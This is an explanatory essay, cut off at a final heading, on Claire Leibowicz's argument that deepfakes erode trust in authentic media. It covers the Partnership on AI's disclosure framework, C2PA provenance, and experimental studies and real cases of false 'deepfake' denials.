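# Claire Leibowicz on the liar's dividend and trust in authentic media

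## Leibowicz, the Partnership on AI and the ways of checking media

Claire Leibowicz is an AI governance researcher at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together technology companies, news organisations, universities and civil society groups. Since 2019 she has argued that synthetic media (images, audio, video or text generated or altered with AI) does harm beyond the people each fake deceives. A deepfake is realistic synthetic media that depicts a person or event falsely. Once people know that anyone can make a deepfake, a person caught on a real recording can dismiss it as fabricated. The benefit of doing so is called the liar's dividend. Audiences may also develop general distrust, a wider doubt about media that nobody has challenged, including authentic media.

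Leibowicz has been at the Partnership since it began in 2016, and for years she headed its AI and Media Integrity programme. *How Collaboration Can Enable Action on AI and Mental Health* (Leibowicz and Saltz, 2026), published in March, gives her title as director of AI, Trust, and Society. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), from May, gives the same title and is the latest dated source for it, so it is the best guide to her position at the end of 2026. The Partnership's staff list, *Our Team*, still gives the older title. Both 2026 pieces deal with how chatbots should respond to people in crisis, so her recent work extends well beyond media, though the Partnership still lists synthetic content as an active workstream in *AI & Human Connection*, the programme that grew out of her old one.

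She is also a part-time doctoral student. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Claire Leibowicz* page, she began her doctorate in September 2021 and broadly studies what truth and authenticity mean in the digital era. She wants to know how camera phones and AI manipulation influence people's belief in what they see. Her master's thesis approached the same problem through an ethnography of smartphone photography in museums.

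*Regulating Reality* (Leibowicz, 2025) draws on 23 interviews. Thirteen were with people from companies, newsrooms and civil society groups that had joined Partnership projects on synthetic media. The other ten were with government policymakers in Europe and North America, whom Leibowicz included partly because they might be more critical of the Partnership. She had worked on the projects herself. After reviewing them, she concluded, in line with her broader argument, that scepticism about AI-generated content can make authentic content harder to verify.

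The project most closely associated with Leibowicz is the Synthetic Media Framework, a set of voluntary recommendations formally titled *PAI's Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media*. ISOJ's *Claire Leibowicz*, a 2025 conference biography, credits her with leading its development. But the Framework is a collective work that more than 100 stakeholders commented on, and it states the Partnership's position, which may not be hers on every point. It covers those who build synthetic media tools, those who create with them, and the outlets and platforms that distribute the results. It recommends that they disclose synthetic content or help others disclose it. Direct disclosure is visible or audible to audiences, such as an "AI-generated" label. Indirect disclosure is meant for software to read, such as a hidden watermark or signed metadata. The Framework also recommends that disclosure not feed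 speculation about content, an early sign of the worry about trust.

Eighteen institutions, including Bumble and TikTok, have adopted the framework. Supporters agree to contribute a case study each year, but the Partnership does not audit or certify them. *From Principles to Practices* (2024), the Partnership's own paper on eleven of those cases, addresses the complaint that voluntary frameworks offer a facade of rigour and concedes that "this is often true". It defends them by arguing that regulation had not kept pace, and that published case studies at least give civil society something to hold companies to.

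### Who stands behind the Partnership

Partnership on AI's own accounts of its founding differ slightly. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* page attributes the founding to AI researchers from six large technology companies (Apple, Amazon, Facebook, IBM, Microsoft, and Google with its laboratory DeepMind) in late 2016, with six nonprofit board members joining the next year. Its *Transparency and Governance* page describes a wider founding coalition that already included civil society and academia. The six companies provided the initial funding through multi-year grants.

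By 2026 the Partnership had 145 partner organisations in 19 countries. Leibowicz writes that most partners are civil society organisations and that public-benefit partners pay no dues. For-profit partners make a charitable contribution every year. According to Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026), companies provided 53% of its revenue in 2025 and philanthropy provided the other 47%. In May 2026, Partnership on AI (2026) announced a $500,000 grant from Humanity AI, a pooled philanthropic fund.

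The Partnership has rules meant to limit donors' influence. Its main corporate funding is not earmarked, its bylaws require equal numbers of company and nonprofit directors, and the Partnership says that directors do not decide the substance of individual projects. Consistent with the bylaws, an undated board roster lists nine directors from companies and nine from elsewhere, with an Apple representative as chair. These rules make it hard for one company to buy a recommendation, but the organisation still has an interest in keeping its corporate members.

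The Partnership's members have a stake in how governments and the public respond to synthetic media. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all make tools that generate it. A norm of marking their output lets them keep offering those tools, while limits on what the tools may produce, or liability for the damage, could cost them much more. Some members also have a stake in provenance, a remedy the Partnership recommends. Leibowicz recounts that in 2020 Adobe, Microsoft, Twitter and The New York Times led an initiative to attach signed metadata to images, which grew into the provenance standard C2PA. An older Partnership biography of her lists Adobe, Microsoft and The New York Times among the members of the steering committee that helped to develop and advise on projects in her field.

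This is a reason to check the advice against outside evidence, but a poor reason to reject it, since the companies know their own products and the same committee included WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video. Leibowicz acknowledges that some people have found the Partnership too close to industry. She regards the tension as typical of bodies that mix companies with their critics, and thinks it makes the Partnership a richer subject for research. That may well be true for researchers, but it is less helpful to a legislator deciding how much weight to give the recommendations.

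### The liar's dividend in its original form

The term "liar's dividend" comes from *Deep Fakes*, a law review article in which Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron (2019) surveyed the damage that deepfakes might do to individuals, elections, diplomacy and journalism. In nearly all of their examples, a fake persuades people that something happened when it did not. They ended the survey with a harm that they called different in kind, because it works through denial.

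A liar can deny the truth by producing a deepfake that seems to contradict the accusation. *Deep Fakes* treats this as a high-risk strategy, since someone may expose the forgery. In the liar's dividend proper, the accused person claims that a genuine recording is a deepfake, without forging anything. Listeners who would once have laughed now have a reason to hesitate, because the public has learned that software can fake recordings convincingly. The denial becomes more believable as the public learns more about deepfakes, so the dividend "flows, perversely, in proportion to success in educating the public".

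Chesney and Citron gave two reasons to expect that some people would accept such denials. People tend to accept claims that please them and discount those that don't, and the existence of deepfakes gives them a convenient excuse. Politicians had also already used the phrase "fake news" to avoid answering damaging reports, and they could use "deep-fake news" in the same way. On this account, a denial may succeed by giving supporters an excuse to ignore the evidence, even if it doesn't convince a neutral observer.

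The two law professors based all of these forecasts on research on cognitive bias and the politics of the day, and they did not measure whether crying "deepfake" works. They also predicted that the public might struggle to believe its eyes and ears in general, but they used "liar's dividend" only for what the liar gains. Leibowicz sometimes uses the term more broadly.

On their account, warning people about fakes also makes false denials more plausible, so somebody has to be able to vouch for real recordings as well as expose fake ones. *Deep Fakes* argued that the detection tools of 2019 were falling behind forgery, and that systems for authenticating content would have limited use until the dominant platforms adopted one.

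### Checking a disputed photograph

Suppose a newspaper photographer catches a city councillor taking an envelope from a builder outside a restaurant. The paper prints the picture, and the councillor says AI made it.

The paper could use detection, which means examining the file for signs that someone generated or altered it. Camera sensors leave a faint pattern of noise, and image generators leave statistical patterns. The shadows and reflections in a fake may also be inconsistent with the geometry of a real scene. Many detectors are neural networks trained on large sets of real and synthetic pictures, and they output a score, such as an 8% chance that the photograph is synthetic. Detection needs no cooperation from whoever made the file, but it gives only an estimate, and a low score means only that the software found few signs of fakery.

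A watermark has to go in at the start. The company that runs an image generator puts a mark in every picture the system produces, either a visible one or a pattern of tiny changes to the pixels that only software can read. Had the councillor's picture come from such a generator, a scan might find the mark. The real photograph has none. But a clean scan does not clear it, because a forger could have used a generator that adds no watermark, or damaged the mark afterwards. (Usage is untidy here: people often say "watermark" for any kind of disclosure, as Leibowicz has noted, and the Framework lists watermarking under direct disclosure although a hidden mark fits its definition of the indirect kind.)

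Labels are the part that ordinary readers see. A social media platform might put the words "AI-generated" beside a picture, or a newspaper might print a note that it has altered one. The label contains no evidence of its own. The platform relies on a source such as a detector, a watermark, the file's metadata or an admission by the person who uploaded it, and the label repeats any mistake in that source. If a detector wrongly flagged the photograph of the envelope, the platform's label would support the councillor's claim that the photograph was fake.

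Provenance is a record of where a file came from and how it changed. Picture desks have long gathered it by hand, asking the photographer for the original file and the other frames from the same minute. C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, is a technical standard for putting such a record into the file with cryptographic signatures. The records that users see are called Content Credentials.

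### How a C2PA record travels with the picture

The record can begin in the camera, if the camera supports the standard. When the photographer presses the shutter, the camera runs the image data through a hash function, a calculation that reduces any amount of data to a short string of characters, called a hash. If a single pixel changes, so does the hash. The camera writes the hash into the record along with details such as the device, the time and, if the photographer allows it, the place. It then signs the record using a private key, a secret number stored in the device. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that this private key produced the signature and that nobody has changed the record since. In an accompanying certificate, a recognised authority identifies the key's owner.

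At the newspaper, the picture editor crops out a passer-by and lightens the shadows. This changes the pixels, so the camera's hash no longer matches them. The editing program therefore writes a second record, with a hash of the edited picture, a list of the changes and a reference to the camera's record, and signs it with its own key. The camera's record stays in the file. The newspaper can add another record under its own name when it publishes the picture.

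When a reader opens the picture in software that supports C2PA, the software computes the file's hash and compares it with the one in the newest record. It checks the signatures against the public keys, then checks whether the certificates come from issuers on its trusted list. If every check passes, the reader can see the picture's history: the camera, the time, the crop, the change of brightness and the newspaper. The original pixels are no longer in the file, so the software cannot compare them with the camera's hash again. The reader has to trust the check that the editing program made when the editor opened the picture.

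Suppose someone paints banknotes into the envelope, using a program that ignores the standard. If the old record is still in the file, its hash will not match the altered picture, and the reader's software will report a problem. If the forger takes a screenshot of the altered picture instead, the new file will have no record. Many genuine photographs have none either, so a missing record doesn't prove that a picture is fake or genuine. A valid record doesn't prove that a picture came from a camera, because image generators can sign their output too, and the record may list an AI model as the source.

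A valid record establishes who signed the file and what origin and editing history they declared for it, but the scene may still not be what it seemed. Two actors could have posed outside the restaurant, or the photographer could have pointed the camera at a screen showing a synthetic image, which the camera would have signed like any other picture. Nor does the record verify a caption such as "Councillor takes bribe". The newspaper can use the record as good evidence against a claim that software invented the picture, but if the councillor says that the envelope held a birthday card, the paper will have to check with the builder.

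## How Leibowicz argues that fakes damage trust in real media

Leibowicz has made her argument in pieces, in short essays, on conference panels and in her interview study. Put in order, it has five steps:

1. AI makes realistic fakes cheap to produce.
2. People learn that anything they see or hear could be AI-generated.
3. Powerful people can then deny real evidence more plausibly.
4. Audiences begin to doubt authentic media, whether or not anyone has denied it.
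5. Correcting individual fakes does not repair that doubt.

Each step is at least partly an empirical claim, but some are much easier to check than others. Hardly anyone now disputes that fakes are easy to make. Leibowicz (2024), in *Lawmakers Push for AI Labels*, an essay for the website Tech Policy Press, pointed to the accessible tools for making realistic content, and the tools have improved since. Wojciak and anlen (2025), in *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection*, described an unprecedented flood of AI-generated content, including deceptive media from that year's war between Iran and Israel. *Holding the Line* (Schellmann, Hwang and colleagues, July 2026) starts from the premise that AI can generate almost anything, from photographs to entire websites.

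The argument holds even if those fakes fool few people. On a June 2023 panel at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, recorded in Dailymotion's *Media Literacy in the Age of AI*, Leibowicz said some social media platforms had told her that propagandists seldom have trouble producing content but find it hard to imitate the behaviour of real accounts. If that is right, AI generation adds fairly little to what propagandists can already produce, but other people can now see how easy it is to make a convincing fake. The supporters of the councillor with the envelope could learn this by typing a request into an image generator, even if they had never seen a deepfake of a politician. In her interview study, Leibowicz traces the change in public awareness largely to the launch of ChatGPT in 2022. Surveys could check how far that awareness has spread.

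Leibowicz told the VivaTech audience that people in power have always used plausible deniability to confuse, and that this will get easier now that anyone can enter a prompt and get an image back. In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) used survey experiments to test a version of this claim about how well denials work.

The claim that audiences will doubt authentic media also depends on people treating photographs and recordings as records of reality. Leibowicz's interviewees agreed that people do. One, who worked in industry, contrasted pictures with text, which readers already take as somebody's account of events. On that view, a photograph has more credibility to lose than a written report. But the interviewees were professionals in the field, so their agreement is better evidence of what the field believes than of how audiences behave.

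Denial and general distrust both grow out of public awareness of deepfakes, but either can occur without the other. The councillor's supporters may seize on the denial and still trust every other picture in the paper. Readers might also grow wary of all pictures in a town where no politician has ever dismissed one as a deepfake.

### The Biden letter and the PBS clip

Her main example is from July 2024, when President Joe Biden ended his re-election campaign in a letter posted on X. Conspiracy theories spread about whether the signature was authentic. The next day a deepfake of Biden cursing about his opponents circulated under a fake PBS NewsHour label. PBS, the American public broadcaster, cleared up some of the confusion by stating from its official accounts that it did not condone misleading alterations to news video.

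Leibowicz presents the letter as a case of people casting doubt on a real artifact by claiming that AI made it. It works well enough as an example of people doubting an authentic document, but she offers no evidence that awareness of AI caused the suspicion. Hostility to Biden or the shock of the news might have been enough, and people can forge signatures without AI. The case also differs from what Chesney and Citron had in mind, which was someone using doubt to escape an accusation. Here the doubters were onlookers, and nobody was using the doubt that way.

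The two cases also help explain why correcting a fake might not be enough, although this is partly an inference from her examples, since she does not argue it at length. PBS could disown the clip, but its statement gave nobody a reason to trust the letter. Exposing one fake does not show that any other file is authentic, and it reminds people that convincing fakes exist. According to Poynter, Yasmin Green, the director of research at Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, went further and warned that even after someone exposes a fake, the public will find it harder to trust any information on that topic. She may be right, but a prompt correction might also reassure people that somebody is checking, and we would need evidence to know which effect is larger.

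### A wider meaning for "liar's dividend"

At VivaTech, Leibowicz credited the term "liar's dividend" to legal scholars and explained it as the idea that, once anything can be AI-generated, "people will increasingly distrust real media". Two months later, in MIT Technology Review's *Why watermarking AI-generated content won’t guarantee trust online* (2023), she defined it as society being so sceptical of all content, because any of it could be AI-generated, that it loses trust in real content.

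Neither definition includes a liar. Chesney and Citron used the term for what a guilty person gains from a false denial, while Leibowicz uses it for general distrust. Green also used it for a loss of public trust. Leibowicz does discuss liars, and in the same VivaTech answer she went straight on to powerful people and deniability. But she tends to describe the dividend as a condition that a society reaches. She spoke of people "hitting" a threshold, and in the magazine essay she wrote of labels that might "usher in" the liar's dividend. In the original sense of the term, a single politician could benefit from the dividend without society reaching any threshold, even in a country where most people still believe most of what they see.

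The two meanings call for different tests. To test the narrow one, a researcher could show the photograph of the envelope to two randomly chosen groups, tell one of them that the councillor calls it a deepfake, and compare how many people in each group still support the councillor. A survey lasting an afternoon might be enough. To test for general distrust, a researcher would show people authentic pictures that nobody has challenged and find out whether they believe such pictures less than they used to, or less than similar people who know little about AI. That takes years of comparable measurements, or an experiment that changes what people know about fakes. A result on one question does not answer the other, because readers might still be losing faith in news photographs even if the councillor's denial failed completely.

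Even if trust had clearly fallen, the cause would be uncertain. Charlie Beckett, a professor of media at the London School of Economics who sat on the same panel, called trust in the media "a completely fake metric". He argued that people trust the outlets they agree with, and tell surveyors they distrust journalists in general because others have encouraged them to be sceptical. Yet during the pandemic, he said, people went back to mainstream news. Leibowicz offered another explanation for distrust, remarking that people often see trusted news sources on platforms they profoundly distrust. A survey that found falling belief in authentic pictures would have to separate the effect of AI from the effect of where people saw the pictures.

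### How the argument developed, 2019 to 2026

In May 2019 the Partnership, the BBC and WITNESS held a workshop in London for news organisations, technology companies, civil society groups and researchers. Leibowicz described the discussion in *Protecting Public Discourse from AI-Generated Mis/Disinformation* (2019), a post co-written with Laura Ellis of the BBC and Sam Gregory of WITNESS. Participants discussed how news organisations could agree on tools to signal to audiences, platforms and machines that their content is "bona fide", and how to do so while avoiding the damage to their reputation when somebody misuses their brand.

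The post does not use the term "liar's dividend", and most of the threats to newsrooms it describes come from fakes that people believe. Journalists might mistake synthetic audio sent to them for legitimate evidence, or someone might publish a fake report under the BBC's name. Partnership on AI's *Safeguarding Trust and Dignity in the Age of AI-Generated Media* (2025) gives a slightly different account of the period, in which newsrooms were increasingly afraid that others would discredit their material as fake. Participants may well have feared that too, and a reliable signal of authenticity would help with both problems. But the post, from June 2019, is better evidence of what they discussed. The 2025 account is a recollection from six years later, when the argument about authentic media was already familiar.

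Shortly before the workshop, a video of the American politician Nancy Pelosi went viral after someone had simply slowed it down. Leibowicz recalled at VivaTech that this made her colleagues ask whether they should be concentrating on AI at all. The question also applies to her argument, because photographs have always been open to manipulation, and more than half of her later interviewees saw synthetic media as part of that longer history. To show that AI is doing new damage to trust, she would need to show a change beyond what Photoshop had already done.

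In September 2021, Leibowicz co-hosted an online event with the USC Shoah Foundation. The announcement, Partnership on AI's *Deepfakes and Holocaust Testimony* (2021), describes a discussion of convincing fakes and ways to preserve historical truth. It does not mention false denials, but recorded testimony is an obvious target for people who want to dismiss real evidence.

When asked at VivaTech whether generative AI was something fundamentally different, Leibowicz talked about volume, accessibility and reach, then said she was "more worried" about the liar's dividend. The moderator, journalist Jeremy Kahn, later asked how close the threshold was. "I don't think we have hit the liar's dividend yet," she replied, adding that some people would say it had already arrived and others that it never would. She was "quite unsure" how anyone would measure it.

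Her answer was candid, but it leaves the claim weak. Without a measure, "not yet" is an impression, and she named no level of distrust that would have changed her mind. In the MIT Technology Review essay that August, she called on researchers and companies to measure attitudes towards information over time, but she still had no measurements to report. She made this call partly because policy teams, she wrote, were understandably worried that labelling all generated content too early would itself make people doubt real content.

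In her 2024 essay, Leibowicz added the Biden letter but did not use the term "liar's dividend." She wrote that AI "bolsters plausibility" for people who want to cast doubt on real artifacts, which is close to the mechanism Chesney and Citron originally described. She did not give a new judgment on whether society had reached a threshold.

Leibowicz's interview study from February 2025 adds another kind of harm. She writes that scepticism about AI can make authentic content harder to verify, which puts the burden on whoever has to prove that the content is real. One policymaker said of fakes that if verification takes four days, the news has moved on. The same delay would hurt a newsroom that has to prove its genuine footage is not fake. Leibowicz also notes that human rights defenders fear synthetic media may make videos of abuses useless as evidence. Her interviewees spoke of "epistemic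 doubt", a loss of confidence in what one can know, on a larger scale than earlier editing tools had caused. Another policymaker, however, felt that synthetic media "hasn't been the big threat that we thought".

At the ISOJ journalism conference in 2025, Leibowicz asked how AI policy could support media as recorders of reality, according to Knight Center's *How AI generated imagery spreads misinformation and confusion*. In RNW Media's *Reclaiming Truth From Bots*, an interview from a journalism festival in April, she said her programme aimed to support newsrooms and ensure that audiences recognise their content as authentic. She had also begun to talk about AI agents, which act on a person's behalf, and imagined an AI version of herself that could hold conversations on a dating app. In her 2024 essay, she had already proposed ways to verify that people online are real without giving up privacy.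 In her work, doubt about whether a recording is genuine was becoming part of a broader doubt about who or what people are dealing with online.

Leibowicz's interview study appeared in the journal *Policy & Internet* in 2026, but her interviews predate the video models that produced the flood of AI videos in late 2025, so they cannot show whether her interviewees would now be more alarmed. There are newer cases to compare with her "not yet". In March 2026, rumours spread that the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was dead, and he posted a video as proof of life. In Citizen Lab's *Netanyahu Posts ‘Proof of Life’ Video* (2026), the researcher Alberto Fittarelli pointed out that Netanyahu had to prove both that he was alive and that his image was not AI-generated. This is a better example of doubt about authentic media than the Biden letter, because the suspicion was specifically about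 AI. Still, a single case about a wartime leader rumoured to be dead reveals little about how people judge an ordinary news photograph.

### Can people learn to doubt only the fakes?

The announcement for the VivaTech session, Partnership on AI's *Media Literacy in the Age of AI* (2023), presented media literacy as a key skill for democracy and human rights. Leibowicz told the audience that it also carries a risk, and asked how one could encourage people to be sceptical without leading them to "just distrust all media that they see". Chesney and Citron had noted that educating the public makes a liar's denial more believable. Leibowicz's concern is broader, because teaching scepticism may make people distrust real media even if nobody lies.

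In July 2024, some X users were right to question the PBS clip, while others were wrong to question Biden's letter. A general instruction to be more suspicious would have encouraged both groups.

An invented example illustrates the trade-off. Suppose students believe 80% of the real clips they see and 60% of the fakes. After a course on deepfakes, they believe 60% of the real clips and 20% of the fakes. On a test with ten of each, their average score rises from 12 to 14 out of 20, so the course appears to work. But if 90 of every 100 clips in their social media feeds are real, the number they judge correctly there falls from 76 to 62. In this example, the course improves their judgement only if fakes make up more than a third of what they see. The same increase in scepticism may therefore be harmful when fakes are rare and sensible when they are common, so a fall in trust isn't always a mistake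 by the audience.

Leibowicz's solution is to teach people more than suspicion. She defines media literacy as the capacity to analyse and interpret all types of information, and she stresses context. A viewer needs to know some history to recognise that an old photograph was staged, or to tell whether a swastika is a Nazi emblem or a South Asian symbol. Viewers also need to understand the institutions that decide what they see. This knowledge can give people reasons to believe a picture as well as to doubt it. She suggested strengthening local newsrooms, which people tend to trust more, and in 2024 she proposed that libraries and similar civic institutions do more to teach media literacy.

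Beckett was less hopeful, saying that people turn to media literacy after finding regulation and market reform too complicated. Beckett also called it unfair to leave citizens with all the responsibility when platforms and news organisations could do more. Leibowicz largely agreed that design and education would not be enough on their own. Researchers can still test her proposal if they count how many authentic clips people believe after the lesson as well as how many fakes they catch.

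## Does the spread of fakes lead people to dismiss real evidence?

The easier of the two claims to test is that false denials help the politicians who make them. Schiff and colleagues tested it in five online experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. They used four real scandals, two from each main party, in which politicians who had since left office made offensive or embarrassing remarks. The material included comments by Todd Akin that both parties had condemned, as Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) recall in *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes*.

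In most of the studies, participants read or watched a report of one scandal and then saw either no reply from the politician or a false denial. In one kind of denial, the politician appealed to uncertainty, saying that "you can't know what's true these days with so much misinformation out there". In the other, the politician blamed opponents and invited supporters to rally. The researchers then asked whether participants would support, defend, vote for or give money to the politician.

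Both denials worked against written reports. Compared with silence, appealing to uncertainty raised support by 0.17 standard deviations and blaming opponents raised it by 0.21, which are small to medium effects in political psychology. In the first study, 44% of people who read the report without a reply said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who also read a denial. Even voters from the opposing party became less opposed to the politician, although Chesney and Citron had expected denials to appeal to people who wanted to believe them.

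Denials worked less well against video. Two of the studies showed nearly 3,500 people a recording of the remarks, and this time the politician called it a deepfake. In three of four comparisons, denial produced no detectable gain in support over staying silent. In the fourth, from November 2022, blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. That survey ran just after the midterm elections, and high partisan feeling may explain the result better than growing awareness of deepfakes. Only 8% of participants had never heard of deepfakes, down from 22% in early 2021, which may have made the denial more believable. But the appeal to uncertainty, which depends most directly on that awareness, still produced no detectable gain.

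The success against text is also weaker evidence about synthetic media than it seems. Those politicians called the story false and misleading, which they could have done before deepfakes existed. In October 2021 the team compared the appeal to uncertainty with a plain denial that did not mention misinformation, and found no significant difference in support. The politicians may have gained simply from denying the story. Schiff and colleagues suggest that plain denials may also work better than they used to because people now expect misinformation, but their experiment could not test this.

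### Why a German experiment found a larger effect

In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel report a much stronger result for video. In early 2024 they showed 182 people in Germany, most of them students, a genuine clip of one of two American state legislators slurring their words. They asked participants to imagine finding it on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read a statement in which the politician either called the video a deepfake or apologised. On a scale from 1 to 7, people who read the deepfake claim rated the two politicians' leadership ability at 4.39 and 4.07, compared with 2.97 and 3.01 among those who read the apology. The deepfake claim also made participants more inclined to think someone had manipulated the video.

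For video, Schiff and colleagues compared the lie with silence, while Grohmann and colleagues compared it only with an apology. A politician who apologises for being drunk at work has confirmed the charge, so part of the gap in leadership ratings between the two responses may reflect the damage done by confessing. Consistent with this, the suspicion that someone had manipulated the video accounted for only 0.20 of the 1.22-point gap in the Grohmann team's statistical model.

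The apology probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the results. When Schiff and colleagues compared a denial with an apology, using written scandals, the denial's advantage was only 0.10 standard deviations, compared with about one standard deviation in the German study. Drunkenness at work bears directly on leadership, whereas a politician who apologises for an offensive remark may win back some respect. The German participants did not know the politicians and could not vote for them. The American participants found about half of their videos somewhat familiar, and people tend to find familiar material more believable. The German study also took place more than a year after the last American one, by which time ChatGPT and image generators had reached a mass audience. Viewers may have become readier to doubt video by then, but the studies differ in too many other ways to tell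 how much the date mattered.

For the councillor with the envelope, calling the evidence a deepfake may well be better than confessing. It is less clear whether it is better than saying nothing, and neither team tested a still photograph. The newspaper may be able to undo some of the damage with a fact check. In another of the American studies, a fact check that rejected the politician's denial eliminated the gain in support, although that gain was small.

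### Do people reject real media that nobody has denied?

*The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) describes two experiments from 2020 that tested for general distrust. In one, 1,396 Americans watched an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half saw the real recording and half saw a deepfake of it. Half of each group also saw a warning above the clip that computers can now make people appear to say things they never said. In the other, 1,925 people watched a real clip from 2002 in which Mitt Romney, a Republican, promised to protect abortion rights, again with or without the warning.

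The warning made people more likely to call both real and fake videos fake, without helping them tell the two apart. This strongly supports Leibowicz's worry that teaching scepticism can damage trust in real media. But the warning appeared directly above the clip, where viewers could easily take it as a hint that it was fake. The researchers had also chosen the Romney clip because an abortion-rights promise from a Republican might reasonably look like a deepfake. Reading about deepfakes might have much less effect on how someone sees an ordinary news video months later.

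More recent work suggests that the type of lesson matters. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) describes an experiment in which brief tips on spotting visual errors improved detection without making participants more sceptical of authentic images. It contrasts this with an earlier study in which repeated training on synthetic faces led people to judge more images as synthetic. Short, specific lessons may therefore be less likely than repeated training to make people doubt authentic images, although one experiment with brief tips can't show what happens after years of warnings.

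People can also reject a lot of real material when they are looking for fakes. In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), participants rejected 28% of genuine clips of unfamiliar faces, against just under 10% of genuine clips of familiar ones. This suggests that audiences may be less likely to believe an unknown eyewitness than someone they recognise. The figures cannot show that distrust has grown, because there is no comparable measurement from before deepfakes existed.

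The experiments found little sign that a politician's false denial also spreads distrust beyond the recording in question. Schiff and colleagues detected no fall in general trust in the media when they compared denials with silence. Trust was lower after a denial than after an apology, but a plain denial had nearly the same effect as one that mentioned misinformation, and the apology may have raised trust by confirming the news report. Grohmann and colleagues found no effect on media trust either. Participants who suspected the genuine video tended to trust the media less, but the correlation was weak (-0.20), and existing distrust of the media may have made them quicker to suspect the video. Both experiments tested only a single denial, so they don't show what repeated denials might do.

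### Readers who trusted a newspaper less and used it more

Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, measured what people did as well as what they said in a survey. Working with the Süddeutsche Zeitung, a respected German newspaper, they gave 17,199 of its readers one of two quizzes in early 2025. One group tried to pick out the AI-generated images from three pairs of pictures. The other had to name the countries where real pictures came from. The AI quiz was meant to show readers how hard it is to spot AI-generated images, and they got only 28% of the answers right, compared with 88% in the other group.

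Concern about misinformation rose by 0.31 standard deviations among readers who took the AI quiz. Their trust in social media platforms and news outlets, including the Süddeutsche Zeitung, fell by about 0.05 standard deviations, although an earlier summary by Campante and colleagues put the fall at 0.1. Yet over the next three days their visits to the newspaper's site rose by 2.5% relative to the other group. After five months, they were about a third less likely to have cancelled their subscriptions.

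Campante and colleagues explain this by the relative value of a reliable source. If AI makes every outlet harder to trust, but a good newspaper can limit the damage by checking its material, readers may trust the newspaper slightly less but need it more. This is plausible for these readers, but 94% of them were already subscribers, and the comparison group rated its trust in the newspaper at 2.91 on a scale from 0 to 3. The extra visits came from heavy readers, while light readers barely changed their habits. One of the researchers also works for the newspaper, which could profit from the effect. A follow-up survey of a different sample in February 2026 found no effect on concern about misinformation, so the alarm may fade even if some of the subscriptions last.

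### Real recordings that people called fake

WITNESS, the human rights group that helped run the 2019 London workshop, operates a Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which passes disputed material from journalists, fact-checkers and human rights defenders to forensic experts. At a July 2025 panel recorded in Digital Watch's *Deepfakes for good or bad?* (2025), Sam Gregory, who runs WITNESS, described three audio cases. In one, a politician called a voter gullible and encouraged lying to them, and the recording proved to be real. In another, a military leader called for the bombing of civilians over a walkie-talkie, and the Force could not establish whether the recording was real. In the third, a politician dismissed real recordings as AI-generated. If the walkie-talkie recording was also real, the leader could escape blame without convincing anyone that it was fake.

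Gregory told Carnegie Council in early 2024 that perhaps most of the cases sent to the Force involved people dismissing real footage as fake. But the Force sees only material that somebody already disputes. Suppose journalists in one country handle 100,000 genuine recordings in a year, and politicians falsely deny 60 of them. If 40 of those reach the Force along with 30 actual fakes, most of its cases will be false denials, even though 99.94% of the genuine recordings went unchallenged. The caseload could also leave out some false denials, because one that everybody believes may never reach an expert. The Force's cases show that people dismiss real evidence, but to estimate how often, we would also need to know about the recordings that nobody sent in.

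In July 2026, a fake and a genuine photograph of US Senator Mitch McConnell circulated within a week of each other. McConnell, 84, had been away from the Senate since a fall in June. On 7 July, an account on X posted a picture of him on life support. Payne (2026), in *FAKE Photo Of Mitch McConnell On Life Support Was Generated Using OpenAI*, checked it with OpenAI's verification tool, which detected a hidden watermark. The picture also had tangled tubes and waxy skin.

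On 12 July, McConnell's office released a real photograph of him with his wife, holding a newspaper. McCullough (2026) recounts in *Social media users spread conspiracy theories about Mitch McConnell after photo release* that the activist Laura Loomer and others said parts of it looked AI-generated. Other users claimed that it dated from 2023, and X's chatbot, Grok, repeated the claim. Two forensic experts found no sign of AI, and the OpenAI and Google tools found no trace of those companies' generators. But one of the experts, Matthew Stamm, said there was no ironclad way to verify a photograph's date once it had circulated online. Schellmann and Kshirsagar (2026) point out in *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact* that a watermark exposed the fake, but no tool could definitively prove that the real photograph was genuine.

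AI also supplied false evidence against the real photograph. One X user posted a sharp close-up of the newspaper, full of garbled print, as supposed proof that AI had made the picture. Thompson (2026), in *FAKE Garbled Newspaper Text Does NOT Appear*, enlarged the original and got only a blur. AI software had invented the letters while "enhancing" the image, and the real page matched that day's sports section in The Washington Post. A week later, people were attributing another suspicious hospital picture to the senator's staff without evidence, according to Payne (2026) in *NO EVIDENCE Mitch McConnell's Staff Posted Hospital Photo Containing Possible AI Glitches*. Leibowicz's argument mostly concerns what people know about AI, but here faulty tools gave them new reasons to doubt a real picture.

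As with the Biden letter, the people who doubted the McConnell photograph were onlookers, so this was not a liar's dividend in the original sense. McConnell's silence also fed the doubt. Fortune (2026) carried an Associated Press report that described weeks of mounting speculation before the senator's statement. On 25 July, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) was still reporting growing calls for McConnell to be more open. People might have doubted any photograph from an office that had said so little, and the claim that this one was three years old did not depend on AI. Schellmann and Kshirsagar write that calling a genuine report machine-made "reliably" produces a liar's dividend. The American experiments with video do not support "reliably", and no one measured how many people the accusations against the McConnell photograph convinced.

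### Beckett's objection

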